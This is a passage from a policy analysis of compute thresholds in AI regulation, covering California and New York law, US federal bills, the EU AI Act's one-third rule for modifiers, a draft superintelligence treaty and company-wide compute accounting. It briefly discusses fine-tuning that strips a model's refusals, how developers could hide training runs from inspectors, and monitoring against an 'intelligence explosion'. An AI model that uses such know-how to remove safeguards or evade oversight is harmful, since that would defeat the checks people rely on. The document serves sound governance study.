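| 15% rule | Not counted | Counted at 16%, total 7.3 × 10^24 | Not counted at 10.5% |

Neither job would bring the 70-billion-parameter model under any of these rules. After the large job, its total is about a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold, and the developer would have to repeat that job 94 times to cross it. The small job barely changes the total.

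The four rules differ more in the last column, where only the wording now in California and New York law clearly covers that model. That wording also handles reasoning training better than the 15% rule, because it counts every FLOP, however the developer uses it. The 15% rule would do better when a second company carries out a large retraining, since it adds the base model's compute regardless of who paid for it.

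### Who checks the number

In practice, developers decide for themselves whether they are covered. SB 53 requires a transparency report to give details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Neither California's law nor New York's prescribes a way to estimate training compute, and near the threshold the choice of method can determine whether a developer is covered. The two standard methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, so a developer who calculates 8 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could get 1.1 × 10^26 by the other.

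If a Californian developer wrongly treats its model as exempt, the state might learn of it from a whistleblower. The law protects employees whose job is to deal with safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, who alone can sue. Penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Even the higher figure is small compared with the $125 million cost of a 10^26-FLOP run.

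California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model or developer is covered. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies disclose evidence about their risks and public bodies can check it. It lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make.

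New York gives its regulator more power to collect information. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will require large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. The act itself requires the statement to include only names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the office can demand other information and write new reporting rules. It could therefore ask for each model's training compute and how the developer calculated it. A company that files false information and fails to correct it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

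Other bills would have given regulators better evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power as well as on developers, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. A cloud company's records of chip-hours are useful because the developer doesn't write them. A 2025 bill in Congress would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An inspector could use those materials to count the parameters and tokens and recalculate the total number of operations.

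### Federal bills in December 2026

The three main bills now before Congress rely more on testing finished models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

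Tests can detect gains from reasoning training, whatever its share of the compute, if the developer finishes that training before the tests. The bills differ on who would run them. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before either internal or external use. Evaluators inside a company could also see training that happens after a first round of tests, and would be well placed to check the developer's compute figures.

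Auditors may be reluctant to find fault with the companies that pay them. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have required Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether the auditing industry remained independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Some outside checks may begin before any of the bills pass. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

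The SAFE AI Act could also limit later training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier model development. Those inputs include compute for reinforcement learning, which the center could cap separately from pre-training compute. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt development would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, by which time a FLOP limit written today could be badly out of date.

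### The dispute over 10^25

The state threshold may miss most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, and lowering it to 10^25 would be the simplest fix. David Sacks attacked the 10^25 figure on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. He argued, EconoTimes reports, that rich companies can afford the fixed costs of regulation more easily than small ones, so a rule meant for the most advanced systems could protect established companies from competition.

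Most of Anthropic's recent models used at most ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, not the hundred times suggested by Sacks's comparison with leading models at 10^27 FLOP. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP also costs about $12.5 million in chip time at the prices used above, excluding failed experiments and salaries, so a company that can pay for it isn't a hobbyist, though it may still be small next to Anthropic.

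The number of models above the lower threshold, 10^25, strengthens Sacks's objection. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 models were above it in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. They expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They based these forecasts on trends from 2017 to 2023 and did not count modified versions of existing models, so a law that covered those versions could apply to many more models.

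Supporters of a lower threshold can reply that a law need not impose the same duties on every developer above it. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act also based duties on developer size. These exemptions address much of the objection about small companies, but a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model before it has any revenue.

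Another option is a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, and that this number would grow much less than under a fixed threshold. But if the largest run is now 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, and the rule would miss most of the Claude models that prompted the concern.

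Even with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the 70-billion-parameter model would remain uncovered after the large job, with a total of 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under California's counting rule, the developer would cross the threshold with a fourth job of the same size. A different company that downloaded the model and ran all four jobs would have used only 4 × 10^24 FLOP of its own, so on the natural reading of California's definition it would have no duties. Sacks's concern for independent developers therefore hardly applies to those who only fine-tune, as long as a federal law keeps that definition. The European Union sets a separate threshold for companies that modify a model, at a third of the original model's compute.

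## How the European Union treats those who modify a model

The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning towards a compute threshold, but the consequences depend on who does it. A developer that keeps training its own model adds to that model's running compute total. Another company can usually fine-tune the same model using up to a third of the original training compute without taking on any duties for the result.

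The Act's duties apply to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

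### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in 2026 and, according to Mayer Brown (2026), became applicable on 27 July. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official text updated to that date, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

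According to the preamble (the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*), the "cumulative" total covers activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. This leaves some doubt about whether training after release counts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) remove most of that doubt for the original provider. They treat anything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must track the model's compute throughout. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by releasing a model first and adding reasoning training later. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission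 bases its enforcement on them.

Providers must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to train a teacher model or a separate reward model does not count. If the small job were a distillation, its developer would therefore count the compute used to generate the text, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

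### The one-third test

Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

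Sometimes a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, for instance because the developer has kept it secret. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22). The Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP.

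The Commission expects a modification above the limit to change a model enough that regulators and companies building on the model need new documentation. It also expects such a modification to use a lot of data, which makes the copyright policy and data summary relevant. For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

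The limit is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute to process on a larger model. The Commission wants to treat modifiers of small and large models equally. For ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, the model's size cancels out:

share of original compute = (6 × parameters × added tokens) / (6 × parameters × original tokens) = added tokens / original tokens

In practice, a modifier becomes a provider by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens. The Commission offers no measurements to justify setting it at a third.

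A relative limit also lets modifiers use more compute as base models grow. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could use 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. That is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published a much stricter draft in April 2025. That draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, set fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk duties. It would also have given systemic-risk duties to a modifier whose compute, added to the known compute of the original model, took the total past 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers below the one-third limit.

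The guidelines do not appear to have been revised in 2026. Mayer Brown dates them to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, since the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later version.

### The large job in different hands

The large job uses 10^24 FLOP, or 16% of the 70-billion-parameter model's original compute. That is less than a third (2.1 × 10^24), so a company that downloads the model and runs the job does not become its provider. If the original developer runs it, the total rises to 7.3 × 10^24, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and even an error that large would bring the total to 9.5 × 10^24, also below the threshold.

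The bottom row of the table applies the same 10^24 FLOP to a model whose original training took 9.5 × 10^24.

| Training | By the original developer | By another company that knows the original compute | By another company that cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | Total 6.3 × 10^24, no presumption of systemic risk | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| Large job | Total 7.3 × 10^24, no presumption of systemic risk | Not a provider, at 16% | Provider, because the limit is 3.3 × 10^22 |
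| 10^24 FLOP added to a 9.5 × 10^24 model | Total 1.05 × 10^25, systemic risk presumed | Not a provider, at 10.5% | Provider, because the limit is 3.3 × 10^22 |

In that last case, the original developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the systemic-risk duties. Another company could produce an identical model and have no duties as a provider, although the April draft would have covered that company.

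A modifier who doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model can also face a much lower limit. The large job uses 30 times the fallback limit for a model without systemic risk, so whoever ran it would become a provider only because the original developer had kept its numbers private. With an open-weight model, the modifier can often avoid this by estimating the training compute from the published numbers of parameters and tokens.

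Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the one-third test never applies to the original provider. Work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. It is less clear who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service. The Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

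It is also uncertain how much of the compute used in reinforcement learning counts. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A modifier could argue that this excludes the compute used to generate attempts. If only the 6 FLOP per parameter per token spent on training counted, the large job would fall from 16% of the original compute to between 9.5% and 12%.

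The guidelines also don't explain whether a company must add up successive modifications, as it would under the 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. If it must, a third large job would take it past the limit.

### What a modifier takes on

A modifier who becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the original model has no systemic risk. The documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary only the data used for it. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier who releases the new model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, needs only the copyright policy and data summary.

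The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet the same requirements as any other provider of such a model.

The Commission expected few modifiers to qualify as providers at first. It called the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and thought the number might rise as companies used more compute for modifications. Its *General FAQ* likewise states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In the April draft, the AI Office had gone further and assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That assumption was doubtful even then, because fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals.

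### The case against one third

The strongest criticism is that compute poorly measures how much a modification changes a model's risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour greatly and unexpectedly. They imagine an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If the organisation does not become a provider, it has no duty to assess the new risks. In their view, neither does the original provider, because it did not do the fine-tuning.

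Afdideh and colleagues extend the criticism to knowledge editing and activation steering, and the test can also miss large gains from reasoning training.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third limit but add "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. If the review revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute the modification used. Fine-tuning on a source known for hate speech would raise concern, while fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data normally would not.

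Defenders of a simple limit can reply that companies need to know in advance whether the law applies to them. Hacker and Holweg accept much of this, and acknowledge that full testing after every fine-tuning job would be a considerable burden for companies without the skills or staff to do it. They also note that the Act's explicit rules on modification cover only high-risk systems, which suggests that legislators wanted the duties for general-purpose models to stay mainly with the original developers.

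That reply works for the many companies whose fine-tuning is harmless, but it doesn't address the hate-speech case. Consequence scanning would help with careless companies, but hardly with someone who removes a model's refusals in order to misuse it, because that person wouldn't do the review honestly.

The Commission may already have some room to act on modifications that use less than one third of the compute, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and the compute figure is only indicative. But its FAQ presents the figure as the condition for becoming a provider, so a modifier could reasonably rely on it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes some of the remaining uncertainty to the Act, which does not clearly define an AI model and so leaves it unclear whether certain modified models are regulated at all.

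### Other rules that reach small modifications

The original provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission makes those who modify a model heavily responsible because the original provider could not foresee the effects of such changes, so it presumably expects the provider to plan for smaller ones. The Commission also refuses to accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model from the systemic-risk category, which makes sense when a small fine-tuning run can remove them. A serious risk assessment of an open-weight model would therefore include the kind of fine-tuning OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

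These duties would not automatically apply to gpt-oss itself or to the 70-billion-parameter model, both of which are below 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. To do so, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. This power is well suited to a model that reasoning training has made unusually capable, but less so to a weaker model that has merely stopped refusing harmful requests.

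Rules on high-risk uses apply regardless of how much compute is used. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains, a provider's responsibilities can shift to someone who modifies a high-risk AI system. A company can also become the provider of such a system by using a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose, as in Hacker and Holweg's example of a personnel department that runs a few job applications through ChatGPT. But they point out that training a chatbot to produce hate speech does not by itself make it high-risk. These rules are not yet fully in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

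### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until a year later. It can now, through the AI Office, demand information from providers, evaluate their models, and require them to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

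According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical talks with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

These powers apply mainly to providers. A company that believes its modification is below the one-third threshold has no duty to report it, so the AI Office might never see the calculation. A person who fine-tunes a model and never supplies it to anyone is not a provider, however much compute they use.

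## Two proposals that count later training

A draft treaty from November 2025 would set one fixed limit on retraining an existing model, whoever does the retraining, whereas the EU's limit for modifiers rises with the size of the base model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI much smarter than humans, for decades if necessary, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

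Other proposals would hold large AI companies accountable for everything they do with their computers, without relying on limits for single training runs. These rules would cover modifications of any size but only by a few companies, whereas the treaty would cover large modifications by anyone.

### A lower limit for existing models

Scher and colleagues treat training differently depending on its size and on whether the model existed before the treaty took effect.

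| Training compute | New model | Model older than the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight | Allowed without oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Allowed with approval | Allowed with approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

The country hosting a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report the code, the data and the expected compute before the run began. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would approve the run in writing and confirm that it used only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt some work, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine.

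The separate limit is a response to open-weight models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall downloaded copies or stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could prevent large modifications. It makes sense for this limit to be lower than the one for new models, because a modifier starts with all the ability that the original training produced.

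The definition of post-training also covers the later stages of training a new model, so a developer might have to keep those below 10^23 FLOP too, although the commentary says the limit is meant for older models. The article on training does not explain how to add up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse to approve a large run that a developer had split into parts, but they would not see any part below 10^22 FLOP.

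### What 10^23 FLOP allows

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models use 37 billion parameters for each token. For ordinary fine-tuning of a model like that, the limit allows

10^23 / (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^11 tokens

or about 450 billion, which is 45,000 times as much text as the small job uses. At 8 to 10 FLOP per parameter per token, it allows 270 to 340 billion tokens of reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero would probably have exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training V3, its base model. That gives roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. Both figures are rough, but the run would have been legal only if the combined estimate were at least six times too high. If every training step took the same compute, DeepSeek would have had to stop after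 about 1,300 of its 8,000 steps.

The limit therefore seems low enough to block the best-documented case of a large gain from reasoning training. The treaty would also ban the large job, which is ten times the treaty's limit but within the EU's.

Enhancements that use less compute would remain legal. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed used less than 1% of the original training compute, which is 10^23 FLOP for a 10^25-FLOP run. A developer would still need approval for any that used more than 10^22 FLOP.

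The limit would also weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of AI training in general becoming three times as efficient each year. If reinforcement learning improved at that rate, a run at the limit could match R1-Zero's training after about 20 months. They also worry that a sudden advance in fine-tuning might come with little warning. The treaty would therefore ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across unmonitored sites, and into more efficient AI chips.

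The small job would need no approval, because it uses about 1/2,400 of the compute at which monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 10^22 FLOP partly because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. This is a good reason to ignore a new model trained from scratch with that much compute, but a weaker reason to ignore the same amount of further training on a strong open-weight model, because far less is enough to remove the model's refusals.

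### How inspectors would check

The treaty would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, or "layers", that inspectors could use. Each layer would have to support four conclusions: that developers described their declared work accurately, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. A cheater would target whichever conclusion was hardest to check, so verification is only as strong as its weakest part. Using several layers provides backup if one fails.

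| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show how much work took place, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | Some technical problems are unsolved, and repeating work needs separate trusted chips |
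| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | The violators may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. They found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested.

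The post-training limit is also small compared with the months of computing on thousands of chips that these layers are meant to verify. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about three days at 40% utilisation, or six days at the 20% assumed for reinforcement learning. Chip features and network taps might reveal such a run because they record what chips do. Power readings would be less reliable. Under the restrictions that Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied, an owner could still hide work equal to about 6% of declared capacity. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that hidden capacity could perform 10^23 FLOP in half a day.

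Unregistered chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which they consider somewhat impractical for a violator. At the same rate, the chips would reach the post-training limit in 73 days. Reinforcement learning would take about six months at 20% utilisation, and the largest models might not fit in the chips' memory. Still, the 16-chip rule would enforce the limit on new models much better than the limit on changing old ones. Rahman, also at MIRI, finds that the rule alone would not prevent large distributed runs, and proposes an amendment.

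Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find hidden data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. If the United States and China both agreed, inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The research ban would be even harder to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new method without attracting attention.

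### Regulating the company instead of the model

A treaty limit on post-training requires someone to identify a run and count its FLOP. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose avoiding this by regulating companies rather than individual training runs. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI R&D in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

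They argue that training compute is becoming too hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count failed runs, artificial training data, and updates to a model that keeps learning while people use it. They also have to decide what to do when a model above the threshold helps discover a way to train an equally capable model below it. American states might answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Casper, Bailey and Schreier also warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes. They propose seven principles for closing these loopholes without discouraging developers from using compute for safety.

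Fine-tuning makes the definitions even harder, because if a law requires a report on every new model, someone has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Reporting every minor change would be a heavy burden, but a general test could miss a dangerous change. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the boundaries between models would have no legal significance. A company would regularly disclose any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any model it was training, storing or using. Between those reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions likely to increase ability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

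Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with bank regulation. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does after shipping it. Models that developers keep modifying are more like the bank's products. The approach also suits companies whose models need less compute than expected. Anthropic, for example, would easily meet the spending test, even though most of its 2026 models may fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

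A company might try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for what to do if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders. At $1.80 per chip-hour, someone would have to run the large job about 400 times in a year to spend $1 billion. The attacker imagined in OpenAI's test would also be far below the threshold.

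### Accounting for all of a company's compute

A regulator who oversees a whole company still needs to know what the company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on the resources used for AI research depends on knowing this. Otherwise, a company could obey the restriction on the chips that auditors watch and ignore it on the rest.

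*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log every computing job, recording its chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or program responsible. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate work that makes the company's models more capable from everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In an illustrative example, 64% of compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers.

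Governments or companies could use these accounts to enforce a cap. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by about a year. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

Accounts like these would solve several of the counting problems that fine-tuning creates. Nobody would have to decide which model each FLOP belonged to. A company's total would include the compute used to train a teacher model, to generate text for its students and to carry out runs that failed. It would also include the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which a modifier in the EU might argue does not count.

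The accounts would be much less precise about individual jobs. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error at a company with a million H100s would be about 20 million chip-hours every two weeks. That is enough for 14 large jobs, or to train a model with well over 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. An auditor could therefore use the totals to confirm that a company had roughly kept to a 15% cap, but not to rule out a particular run.

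The small job should appear in the log, but the public would almost certainly never hear of it. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work, chosen at random with each project's chance proportional to its compute. If such projects used 4% of that company's compute, a three-chip-hour job would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of being chosen. Removing a model's refusals might not count as capabilities work, since it doesn't necessarily make the model more capable. An auditor looking for such jobs would have to search the log by purpose or dataset.

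A rule can also apply to any change in the weights, however small. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute these companies use for such research. It would also make them wait for a set period after the last change to a frontier model's weights before using that model to automate AI research. Read literally, the bill would restart the wait after even the small job. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

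In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge caps to be as good as such waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes encouraging companies to move resources away from automated AI research only once that research passes a risk threshold. A conditional rule would interfere less while the risk was low, but someone would have to judge the risk. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that such judgements are subjective, which makes rules based on them more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

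### What each approach would cost

| | Treaty | Company-wide rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | All clusters above 16 H100s, chip factories and many AI researchers | Five to ten companies in the United States |
| What inspectors or auditors see | Code and data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, and how registered chips are used | Records of every job, including some customers' conversations |
| Research elsewhere | Banned if it would significantly improve general-purpose training or AI chips | Not directly affected |
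| Small job | Allowed | Logged at a covered company, otherwise missed |
| Large job | Banned | Counted at a covered company, otherwise missed |

The treaty would affect many people with no connection to the leading companies. A university with 64 H100s would have to register them and get approval for any run that used them for more than about two days at the utilisation Scher and colleagues assume. Governments would interview researchers, follow where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that letting a few people control superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom.

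Company-wide rules would cover far fewer organisations but involve closer monitoring of each. The logs would contain customers' conversations unless the company had promised not to keep them. Safety research could also suffer, because Dean and Larsen count towards the cap any work that also improves capabilities. But their scheme would leave universities and small companies free to do ordinary research, including most fine-tuning.

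A government could use both approaches, relying on audited accounts for the biggest companies and the treaty's limit for everyone else. The small job would still be unregulated outside those companies. Lowering the treaty's limits far enough to cover it would raise Shavit's objection to monitoring personal computers. Scher and colleagues share that objection, which is one reason they want to restrict research into more efficient training.
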